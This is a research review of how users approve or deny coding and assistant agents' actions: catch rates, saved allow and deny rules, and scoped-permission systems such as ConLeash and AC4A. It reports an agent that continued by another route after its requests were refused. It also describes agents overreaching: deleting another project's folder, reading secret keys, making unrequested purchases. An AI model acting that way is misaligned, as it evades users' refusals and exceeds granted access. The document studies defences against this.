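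Three quarters of people in the survey check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when the request is unexpected. These sensible habits may explain why the game's players caught most of the destructive commands, but they offer less protection against commands that only read data. Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more willing to approve read-only access. Yet 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, which is what approving a command that prints a credentials file does. Many of the players who approved `cat ~/.aws/credentials` would presumably have refused if the prompt had been worded "read your cloud password".

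Interviewees stopped reading approval prompts mainly because the requests became familiar. One participant worried about permissions at first, then saw that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. Others stopped reading because there were too many requests or a deadline was close. One complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster. Some paid less attention because the agent ran in a sandbox, which is a much better reason.

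Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who has approved the same kind of command twenty times may want the prompts to stop, or may have been in a hurry. This ambiguity is a problem for any system that uses past answers to decide what to allow.

Refusing a command may not prevent its result. One participant who was debugging with Codex refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but continued another way, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still following the intent of the refusals. The catch rate counts a refused command as a success, so it overstates protection if the agent then reaches the same result in a way that needs no approval.

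These are all self-reports from volunteers recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media. The 13.6% catch rate suggests that some people who say they read carefully don't.

A larger survey found little sign that developers who review their agents' code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, from installing packages to running destructive commands. In all, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

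Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents probably both hear about more problems and check less, in ways that the survey's measures of use didn't capture. It's less likely that hearing about problems made people careless.

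Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The effects of a command are often harder to check because they may never appear in the code.

### Would fewer prompts be enough?

Figures from Anthropic's experiment suggest that reducing approval fatigue by asking less often would help, but that most harmful commands would still run. Suppose a harness asks about every harmful command, along with so many harmless ones that the user blocks only 5% of the harmful ones. Then 95% of the harmful commands run. Now suppose the harness asks far less often but still covers 90% of the harmful commands, and the user catches 17% of those, as testers did early in a session. The user then blocks 0.9 × 0.17,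 or about 15%, of all harmful commands, which is three times as many as before, but the other 85% still run.

Fewer prompts might help more if the remaining ones were much more likely to be about something dangerous. People caught 45% to 66% of dangerous requests in the studies where danger was common, and browser users heeded most warnings from a list that was nearly always right. This would require the harness to recognise dangerous commands well enough to skip prompts for most others. It might then be able to refuse many dangerous commands itself, and ask the user only about cases that depend on something only the user knows, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch.

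Prompting users less often doesn't help them judge a command if the prompt doesn't tell them what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that 31 involved an uninformative approval prompt. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`.

In a larger group of reports, 80 of the 290, users had switched to automatic approval of every action. They had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's experiment doesn't cover such users, because every tester had to answer the prompt.

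## What rules do people set, and do those rules protect them?

Users can also cut down on prompts by saving rules in advance. Anthropic published figures for June 2026 on how people had set up the command-line version of Claude Code:

| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand |
| 5% | People with a rule that allows any shell command |
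| Another 43% | People with a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*` or `node:*` |
| 62% | Users who had worked in the mode without prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions, not people, that started in the mode without prompts |

The rule `python:*` is another way of writing `python *`. Anthropic considers interpreter rules nearly the same as a rule for any command.

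Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who had written a rule had written one with practically no limits. In the second, about 24% of all users had such a rule.

The 62% is even harder to interpret because it combines people who once saved `npm test *` with people who have turned off every prompt, and those are very different risks. All the user figures count people who have a setting, not commands that ran because of it, so a Python rule saved for one project and forgotten counts as much as one the agent uses every day.

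These figures also come from before auto mode became the default. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the automatic reviewer still checks those commands. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Many allow rules, few deny rules

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. They were all of the type in which Claude Code saves "don't ask again" answers, so they mix rules that people typed with rules that they accepted at a prompt. The most relevant allow rules were:

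| Allow rule for | What it permits | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | Deleting files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Downloading from or sending data to any server | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Sending code to a shared server | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Running any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` | Running any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Running any shell command | 2.6% |

At most 31.5% of the files had a rule for Python, Node or Bash, and the true share is lower if some files had more than one of these rules. That seems more consistent with the lower reading of Anthropic's figures, but the two sources count different things, since one developer can have a file in every project. Most developers also don't publish these files, so UpGuard's sample probably overrepresents people who are careless with their settings.

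Only 1.1% of the settings files UpGuard collected had any deny rules. This matters most in the mode without prompts, in which a quarter of sessions started in June. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, allow rules have no effect in that mode because commands run anyway, but deny rules still block commands. Some users may keep their deny rules in another settings file that UpGuard didn't collect, so the share of users with deny rules is probably higher than 1.1%.

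Developers often write prohibitions as instructions to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examines 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions for Claude Code. A language model picked out 870 security rules in them and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule.

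A deny rule can enforce the instruction "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. Permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can match a command or a file path but can't check what a commit contains. A developer can't tell from the file containing these instructions which of the two is enforceable.

The study checked only whether a control existed, not whether developers had turned it on, and its search found only about two thirds of the rules in the files. But it suggests that deny rules are so rare partly because many of the things developers want to forbid depend on content or circumstances that a deny rule can't express.

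A saved rule can also allow something the user wants to forbid, without the user noticing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23.4% of practitioners said they would never let an agent delete files. Any of them who saves a rule allowing `python *` has allowed deletion, since a Python program can delete files.

### An experiment with standing rules

Settings files show what people have allowed, but not whether their rules stop an agent from doing things they don't want. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which analysed results from 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

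The day had 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

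Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, but Yan compared three ways of deciding whether it would run.

**Per-action approval.** These participants allowed or denied every action.

**Automatic review.** Before the study, a model judged each action. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The model couldn't refuse an action, so the participant still had to stop the overreach. But in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer can block a command itself.

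Before the day began, these participants set one standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could allow the action, require the participant to be asked each time, or forbid it. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

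| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjustment for the order of the actions and other factors, people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14.5 points less than people with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

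In all three designs, most of the necessary actions went through, including 94.1% under per-action approval and 96.9% under automatic review, so participants weren't simply refusing more or fewer actions across the board.

The standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. Setting the four rules took about 31 seconds, and the total saving was only 13 seconds, which could be due to chance. Each prompt took people eight or nine seconds, so developers who see dozens or hundreds of prompts would save much more time than these participants did.

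### Most rules said "ask"

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules between them. Only 10 of these allowed a category of action and 16 forbade one. The other 114 were set to "ask", and almost half of the group chose "ask" for all four categories.

Across the group, the seven cases of overreach came up 245 times:

| Rule | Cases of overreach | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
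| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 had the user's approval at the prompt. Careless allow rules accounted for only 15.

Standing rules protected people less than per-action approval because people with rules approved more of the overreach they were prompted about. They said yes to 67% of it, compared with 40% under per-action approval. If they had also said yes to 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, almost the same as the 59.6% blocked under per-action approval.

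The approval rate may be higher partly because people who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about it later, so the prompts went mostly to people who were more open to such requests. This can't explain the 20-point difference in protection, because that difference includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

People may have relaxed because setting rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. A prompt may also have reassured them by showing that the assistant was following their instruction to ask first. The study didn't collect participants' reasons, so it can't test either explanation. The study does show that feeling in control is a poor guide to protection. Participants reported similarly high control in all three designs, yet 33 of the 35 people with standing rules approved at least one overreach action.

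### Stating a preference and settling a decision

Before the day began, everyone also answered eight questions, two for each category, about whether they wanted the assistant to do something by itself, ask first or never do it. In three of the categories, one question was about something the user had requested and the other about something they hadn't.

In 66 of the 140 pairs of examples, participants with standing rules gave two different answers, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. That's reasonable, because one rule can't match both answers. In 52 pairs, both answers were "ask", and nearly all of these also became "ask" rules. In the other 22 pairs, people answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but only 11 of these became the matching rule, and most of the rest became "ask".

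Participants also contradicted their earlier answers when prompted. In 56 cases, the assistant asked permission for a kind of overreach that the participant had said it should never do, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or they may have paid less attention. Either way, a "never" rule would have refused the action.

Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Users who choose "ask" prefer to decide case by case but commit to nothing in advance, so they have to notice overreach as it happens, which people are bad at.

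The categories made it hard to commit to anything firmer:

| Category | Necessary actions | Overreach actions | People who chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 31 of 35 |
| Send or publish information | 3 | 2 | 31 of 35 |
| Delete something | 2 | 1 | 29 of 35 |
| Access private information | 0 | 2 | 23 of 35 |

Never allowing spending would have blocked the lounge pass and the insurance, but also the ride to the airport, while always allowing it would have let all three through. In practice, the 16 "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions along with the 31 cases of overreach.

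Private information was the exception. A "never" rule would have blocked both cases of overreach with no downside, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They set their rules before seeing any of the day's actions, so they couldn't have known how it would turn out. A user who expects to need an assistant's help with a bank statement one day has a good reason not to choose "never".

Other research also suggests that "ask" often reflects what people want. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which 203 people in the United States imagined a future assistant that needed their data for tasks such as banking or planning a trip. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or with a request to be asked again next time. The same person would often share one type of data, such as their location, with one app but not with another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. In the survey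 by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, while 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

Developers in Anthropic's figures seem to have the opposite problem. A rule that allows `python *` approves every matching command in advance, while "Ask me before you delete anything" leaves the user to decide on each deletion. Neither rule separates the actions the user wants from those they don't.

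Yan suggests showing users what an "ask" rule means before they choose it, for example by previewing some of the actions that would trigger a prompt and estimating how often prompts would appear. For actions users can undo, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which they can cancel. The countdown could spare people many prompts, but it would protect only users who are watching.

### How far the result goes

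The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval includes a difference of 8 points, which would hardly matter, and one of 32 points, which would mean that standing rules are much worse than approving each action.

The assignment to groups was also only partly random. The standing-rules group was smaller than the others at first, so Yan recruited more people and put all of them in it. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the earlier participants, the gap grew slightly, to 25 points, with an interval from 10 to 40. The late recruits are therefore unlikely to have caused the result, but this check includes only 16 people with standing rules.

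The early group sizes are also a little odd. After exclusions, 34 people had per-action approval, 44 had automatic review and 16 had standing rules. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if each person had an equal chance of joining each group. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to set rules first. If so, those who finished may have differed from the other groups in patience or interest, and it's hard to say in which direction this would bias the result.

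Yan counted anything beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the user would mind. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport, which suggests that most found the call helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of overreach instead of 59.6%. The exclusion doesn't improve the case for standing rules, because people with those rules were more likely to approve each of the seven actions when prompted.

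The study's most important limitation for coding agents is that it used everyday tasks and four very broad categories. A rule for "delete something" covers both junk mail and work records. A prefix rule such as `npm test *` is much narrower, and a developer can set it after seeing the command run many times. Developers repeat the same few commands all day, so a few safe allow rules can remove a large share of their prompts. The study gives little reason to doubt such rules. Its findings apply better to ask rules for risky commands such as `git push`, where the user's decision at the prompt is still the only protection.

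The study's participants had no real money or data at stake. People might set stricter rules for their own bank account, or they might be just as reluctant to commit to a rule. The study also compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so it can't show that writing their own rules made people less careful.

### Why did these people do better than Anthropic's testers?

The people in this study who approved each action blocked 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. Even those with standing rules blocked overreach at nearly three times Anthropic's rate. The studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which differences explain the gap, but the data make some explanations less likely than others.

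Technical skill doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups. Yan excluded people who worked in software, while Anthropic describes its participants as professional testers, and Willison quotes a chart caption in which they are "paid developers". Yan's less technical group did better, although its requests were also easier to understand.

Those plain-language requests are a plausible reason. People can tell what will happen from "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass," but they can tell from a shell command only if they know how to read it. Yan's study can't show how much the descriptions helped, because all participants saw the same ones. Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt showed while keeping the number of requests and the share of unsafe ones the same. People approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with the most informative one, so better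 information can make a large difference. But even people with the conventional prompt blocked 45%, so a clearer description probably accounts for only part of the gap from 13.6%.

The shorter session probably explains little, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. Fewer prompts didn't help within Yan's study either, where people with automatic review answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked slightly less overreach.

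That result is also some evidence against the idea that people would catch more if a larger share of prompts were about something dangerous. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts under automatic review and 7 of the 18 under per-action approval, and people didn't block more of it under automatic review. However, dangerous requests were common in both cases, so the comparison can't show what happens when they rise from one command in a whole coding session to more than a third of all requests.

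The participants also had a different job. Yan told people that their task was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers were busy coding. To recognize overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for, Yan's participants only had to remember the assistant's task.

The questions before the task may also have made Yan's participants more careful, and Anthropic's testers had no such warning. Participants had to say, for example, whether the assistant should read private messages that the user "didn't ask it to touch", and the same request came up later in the simulated day. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which reports the study of 203 people described above, notes that asking about privacy at the start of a study can make people more cautious throughout.

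Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by repeating Anthropic's coding sessions and swapping in the same dangerous commands, but showing half of the testers a plain-language description of what each command would do. If those testers still approved most of the dangerous commands, the interruption or the rarity of danger would be the more likely cause, and clearer prompts alone wouldn't solve the problem.

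## Can software choose a sensible scope from one approval?

Many developers save rules as broad as `python *`, while most participants who set standing rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* chose "ask" rather than commit to a decision. Several research groups are trying an approach between the two, where the user answers a prompt about one action and software infers a reusable rule from the answer.

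One approval is weak evidence of what else the user would allow. Suppose an agent asks to read `main.py` and the user says yes. That answer fits a rule for this file, for the project's source code or for every file on the computer. A rule can *overfit*, covering so little beyond the approved case that the agent has to ask again for `utils.py`, or *overgeneralise*, letting the agent read a password file that the user would have refused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes the same two errors in systems that estimate an agent's permissions from its task.

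How far to widen a rule depends on what each error costs. Suppose a wider rule spares the user *n* prompts that take time *p* each, but also covers *m* harmful commands that would each take time *h* to put right. A prompt would have stopped only a share *c* of those commands, the user's catch rate, so the wider rule is worth having if

*n* × *p* > *m* × *c* × *h*.

Suppose the wider rule saves the user 200 prompts of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in all, but allows one harmful command that the user would have had a 15% chance of refusing. The wider rule is then better if the harm would take less than 200 minutes to repair (30 minutes divided by 0.15). The counts of prompts and harmful commands are invented, but the calculation shows why one scope can't suit every command. Rebuilding a deleted output folder takes a few minutes, while dealing with a leaked cloud key could take days. To choose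 a scope well, software needs some estimate of what a command could damage, and the command's opening words are a poor guide to that.

### A boundary with four parts

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's calls to connectors, including connectors that search and edit files on the user's computer. Many harnesses offer only "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole connector tool. Someone who always allows a file-search tool after one search in a sales folder has also allowed it to search their entire home folder.

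ConLeash instead describes each call by a *boundary* with four parts:

| Part | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the data comes from | Exact file, parent folder, local machine, the agent's own context, internal network, public internet |
| Destination | Where the data goes | The same list |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data is sensitive | Sensitive, not sensitive |
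| Effect | What the call does | Read, write, delete, run code, start another process |

For example, if an agent reads `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps encrypted user passwords, the source is the local machine, the destination is the agent's context, the data is sensitive and the effect is "read". ConLeash tracks sensitivity from one call to the next, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file, the archive is treated as sensitive too.

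Places are ordered from narrow to wide, so a wide grant can cover narrower calls. An exact file is narrower than its parent folder, which is narrower than the whole machine, and the internal network is narrower than the public internet. The agent's context is outside this order, so a grant to read files into it never covers sending them anywhere else. For sensitivity and effect, a grant lists the values it permits, and a call must use only those values.

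Write a call's four parts as *s*, *d*, *t* and *e*, in the order of the table, and a saved grant's parts as *S*, *D*, *T* and *E*. The grant covers the call exactly when

*s* ≤ *S* and *d* ≤ *D* and *t* ⊆ *T* and *e* ⊆ *E*,

where ≤ means "the same or narrower" and ⊆ means "contained in". Suppose a user has allowed an agent to read non-sensitive files in the project folder. The agent can then read `main.py` without a prompt. Deleting `main.py` falls outside the grant because of its effect, reading a file in another folder because of its source, and reading `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords, because of its sensitivity.

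The labels are so coarse that two different folders can both count as "parent folder". On the labels alone, a grant for `/project/src/` would also cover `/project/secrets/`, so ConLeash can attach a path pattern to a grant. The order of the two networks is also doubtful. Under this order, a user who lets an agent send data to the public internet also gives it access to services on their own network, where a developer's test database may be less well protected than a public website.

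### From two approvals to one rule

ConLeash handles every call in the same loop:

1. **Label.** A language model reads the tool's description and the call's arguments and assigns the four labels.
2. **Check.** A solver, which is ordinary software that applies logical rules, compares the labels with the saved rules. If a grant covers the call, it runs. If the call breaks a prohibition that the user has set, ConLeash refuses it.
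3. **Ask.** If the rules don't settle the matter, the user gets a prompt that offers several scopes.
4. **Save.** ConLeash saves the chosen scope as a rule and uses it to check the next call.

When several saved rules cover a call, ConLeash's solver follows the most specific one and prompts the user if equally specific rules disagree. In Claude Code, a broad deny rule always overrides a narrow allow rule. ConLeash gives that priority only to the user's prohibitions, which Li and colleagues call *invariants*.

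In Li and colleagues' example of the saving step, the user always allows the agent to read `main.py` and, later, `utils.py`. ConLeash then raises the source from "exact file" to "parent folder" and replaces the two rules with one for reading non-sensitive files in the project folder, so that a third file doesn't bring a third prompt. The other three parts stay the same, so the agent still needs a new approval to change the files or send them anywhere.

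In theory, Li and colleagues want the smallest set of rules that reproduces all the user's past decisions. On its own, that goal overgeneralises. If the user has approved every request, a single rule that allows everything reproduces those decisions as well as the folder rule does, and is just as small. Only a past refusal would rule out the broader rule.

ConLeash avoids this problem by leaving the choice to the user. Its prompt offers a short list of scopes, each somewhat wider than the last. For a file called `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the options include that file, everything in its folder and everything under `/project/src/`. Some options widen one of the labels instead. In one example from Li and colleagues, the label widens from the local machine to the public internet, which is a very large step for one click. ConLeash's protection therefore depends on whether the user picks a sensible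 scope.

In a longer example, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry and sets an invariant that it must never send files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. The agent needs to search for prices, so the user allows searches in `/project/sales/`, and later searches there run without a prompt. When the agent tries to search `/home/`, the user gets a new prompt. Suppose the user agrees, and the agent finds a sensitive file there, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash blocks the email even though the user approved the search, because the archive is still sensitive and the recipient is outside the company.

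### Accuracy on 984 traces

To test the system, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 traces, each a sequence of 2 to 19 tool calls. A language model wrote the traces from the descriptions of 13 real connector servers, including Slack's and Gmail's, and the researchers reviewed them. In most traces, the early calls lead to a grant and a later call goes beyond it, but in 203 traces no call goes beyond the grant.

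ConLeash made the right decision in 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier grant and caught 341 of the 356 that broke an invariant. It missed the other 15 partly because its labels can't express some prohibitions. For example, ConLeash can't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because no label identifies company email addresses.

However, Li and colleagues produced the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own loop, so the benchmark mostly measures whether the language model assigns labels consistently. Consistency matters because the solver can only be as good as the labels it receives. When the model labelled a call more strictly than an earlier, similar one, ConLeash issued a needless prompt. But the benchmark can't show whether the boundaries match the limits that users care about.

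Small errors also add up over a session. ConLeash got every step right in 96.1% of traces that used one server but only 82.6% of traces that used several, and the traces averaged fewer than four steps. The real sessions that Li and colleagues collected averaged about 29 calls. If each call had an independent 1.8% chance of an error, only about 59% of sessions of that length would be free of errors. Most of the errors would be needless prompts.

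The checks take longer than the 8.2 milliseconds per step reported in the paper's abstract, a figure that covers only the solver. The model needs another 4.69 seconds to label each call, which would add more than two minutes to a session of 29 calls. Li and colleagues expect preparing and storing labels in advance to remove most of the delay. That should work for calls that recur, but a call with new arguments would probably still need the model.

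### Fifty real sessions

Li and colleagues also collected 50 sessions from six developers at two companies, who used VS Code's Copilot with connectors in their daily work. The researchers labelled each of the 1,435 tool calls and found 291 boundary crossings, calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash caught 278 of these, or 95.5%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped 6 when the researchers replayed the sessions through auto mode, and a tool-wide "always allow" stopped none.

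In one session, the agent was working in a folder called `projectA` and later deleted a folder in `projectB`. The automatic reviewer allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only `projectA`. A misread instruction could easily cause such a deletion, and the user might not notice for weeks.

The figures 278 and 6 count boundary crossings, so they don't show that ConLeash is 46 times as good at preventing harm. Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using their own definition of a boundary, and the labels don't record whether the developer minded. An agent that reads a file in a second project because the task needs it has crossed a boundary but done nothing wrong. The automatic reviewer looks for dangerous actions, and it blocked 89% of them in Anthropic's experiment. Li and colleagues say the two systems address complementary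 problems.

The comparison also counts only catches, so a program that prompted for every call would have caught all 291. Li and colleagues give no rate of needless prompts for these sessions. Even with no needless prompts, 278 prompts in 50 sessions is more than five per session, or nearly one for every five calls. At that rate, a developer whose agent makes hundreds of calls a day would face dozens of prompts, probably for mostly harmless calls, and would start approving them out of habit.

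*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least-privilege systems. The criteria it proposes include detection, false denials and the burden on users. The real sessions provide some evidence about detection but very little about the other two.

### Sixteen people choosing scopes

Li and colleagues ran a study with 16 participants to see how people use the scoped options. Each participant completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts, which offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for the whole tool. The agent's actions came from recordings, and in four of the six tasks the agent did more than the user had asked. In the coding task, for example, it fixed a bug and wrote a test as requested, then read a secret key and changed a shell startup file.

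Lasting grants made up 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Under ConLeash, all of these grants had limits, and they let 41.9% of the tool calls run without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

These results show that people will accept a narrower lasting grant than the usual broad one when a prompt offers it. Some of the increase in lasting grants may come from the number of options, though, because ConLeash offered several lasting grants and the ordinary prompt offered only one. Even a participant who clicked at random would have chosen a lasting grant more often with ConLeash.

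The participants may also have been more careful than usual because one of the researchers moderated each session over a video call. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, but in the study they chose it in only about one in eight decisions with the ordinary prompts.

Li and colleagues compared how often people gave lasting grants and how they rated the two designs, but they don't report how many of the agent's excessive actions people refused. An extra prompt protects the user only if the user refuses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with standing rules approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. ConLeash's users gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 for their confidence that later actions would stay within what they had intended, compared with 3 for the ordinary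 prompts. If that confidence made them less careful, some of the gain would disappear.

The evidence is more encouraging for invariants, which don't depend on the user's attention at the prompt. The 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words for three further tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash turned 45 of them into working rules. One model call drafts a rule and another writes test cases, and ConLeash redrafts the rule if it fails any of them. The three failures were vague requests such as "don't touch my photos". However, each task told participants what to protect, and users with an open-ended job may not think of the right prohibition beforehand.

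### Boundaries for shell commands

Li and colleagues argue that the same approach would suit agents that use the command line. One approval for read-only work in the project could cover many different commands, without a separate prefix rule for each. Claude Code and Codex already run most read-only commands without asking, so the larger gain would have to come from commands that do more than read.

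Under a boundary, `npm test` would probably count as running code in the project folder. A grant for that would cover the test runs, but `npm publish` would still prompt because it sends data to the public internet. This looks better than the prefix rule `npm *`, which covers both commands. However, the grant might also cover `python cleanup.py` in the same folder, which the prefix rule `npm test *` doesn't. So neither boundaries nor prefixes are always narrower.

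The model also has to predict what a command will do before it runs. If a script called `npm run analyze` sends its output to an outside server, a model given only the command line will probably label it as local work. A sandbox with the network closed would block the upload however the model labeled the command. A harness could turn the approved boundary into sandbox limits, so that if a user approves "run code in this folder", the command can write only there.

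ConLeash also can't determine what data arbitrary code has accessed, so it marks all output from that code as sensitive. This is a cautious choice for an office assistant that seldom runs code, but a coding agent runs code all day, so nearly everything it handled would soon be marked sensitive. Users would have to answer more prompts or routinely grant access to sensitive data, and the label would no longer distinguish a password from a test report.

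### Predicting the user's answer

Software can also predict the user's answer instead of relying on a rule. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests this with the answers of the 203 people who imagined a future assistant asking for their data. Its predictor combines a language model, which is given the person's own earlier answers as examples, with *collaborative filtering*, which uses the answers of people who responded similarly, much as an online shop recommends products.

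The predictor matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it decided only the cases in which it was confident. With no history from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier tasks improved that by 10.8%. A few earlier answers therefore help, but not enough for the predictor to decide alone.

In the study, about 85% of participants either allowed all the data requests about entertainment or refused them all, and the figure for smart-home devices was about the same. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did so. Someone's answer about a music app is therefore a much better predictor of their next answer about entertainment than an answer about a bank account is of their next answer about finance. If shell commands work the same way, software could safely generalise from an approved test run but should be cautious after an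 approved command that uses a password. That's a guess, since the study covered data sharing, not shell commands.

Accurate predictions can also repeat people's mistakes. At least once, 97.0% of participants shared more than a task needed. When participants mistook an unnecessary item for a necessary one, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learns from such answers will overshare in the same way, and it will still look accurate because the test compares its predictions with what users did.

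A harness that learned from users' answers to approval prompts would have the same problem. Users approve more than nine in ten prompts in Claude Code, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be right more than 90% of the time and stop nothing. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system for coding agents that learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback, and uses them to adjust when the agent asks for input. The feedback may be more useful than the decisions, because developers can give a reason in a comment such as "never touch the release branch" but not by clicking "yes".

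### Working out the missing permission

AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) computes exactly which permission an action still lacks instead of guessing what the user wants. Each application arranges its data as a tree, and a permission combines a place in the tree with an action such as reading or writing. A calendar's tree goes from year to month to day, so a permission for 2026 covers every month in that year.

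Suppose a user has let an agent read January's calendar, and the agent asks for everything from 1 January to 15 February. AC4A subtracts each existing grant for the same action from the request. This leaves 1 to 15 February, so AC4A denies the request and shows the user those dates. If nothing had been left, it would have allowed the request.

The user sees which permission is missing, instead of having to choose between allowing one call and allowing everything. In "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user to grant the permission, and in "Skip" mode it looks for a way to do without it. In "Infer" mode, a language model drafts the permission and the user confirms it. In "YOLO" mode, the model's draft takes effect without confirmation. Sharma and Grossman say that "YOLO" mode is "not secure at all" beyond keeping a record.

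Even when the remainder is exact, the scope can be too narrow or too wide. If the application counts in days, an agent that reads a little further each week will keep asking for approval. If it rounds to whole months, the remainder in the example is all of February, and approving it grants nearly twice as many days as the agent needed.

Each application must supply code that translates a request into places in the tree, and AC4A trusts that code. If the code maps a request to January only, but the request also reads part of February, AC4A allows the extra days. The translation is easy for a file-reading tool, whose requests name the file, but practically impossible for `npm test`, because the command line doesn't list the files that the tests will open. Someone would also have to write the translation for every program an agent might run. OpenCode's table of prefix lengths for about 130 commands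 gives some idea of the work involved.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on the history of a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These examples show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how many prompts real users would see or how much access they would grant.

### A rule that fits one case

An approval can depend on facts that no label or tree contains. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email and receives a message asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and often only the user knows which. If the user approves a reply to one sender, "send event details to people who ask" would be a reasonable generalisation but a bad rule, because the agent could also send them to strangers. ConLeash would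 apply much the same boundary to both senders unless the user had limited the grant to particular recipients.

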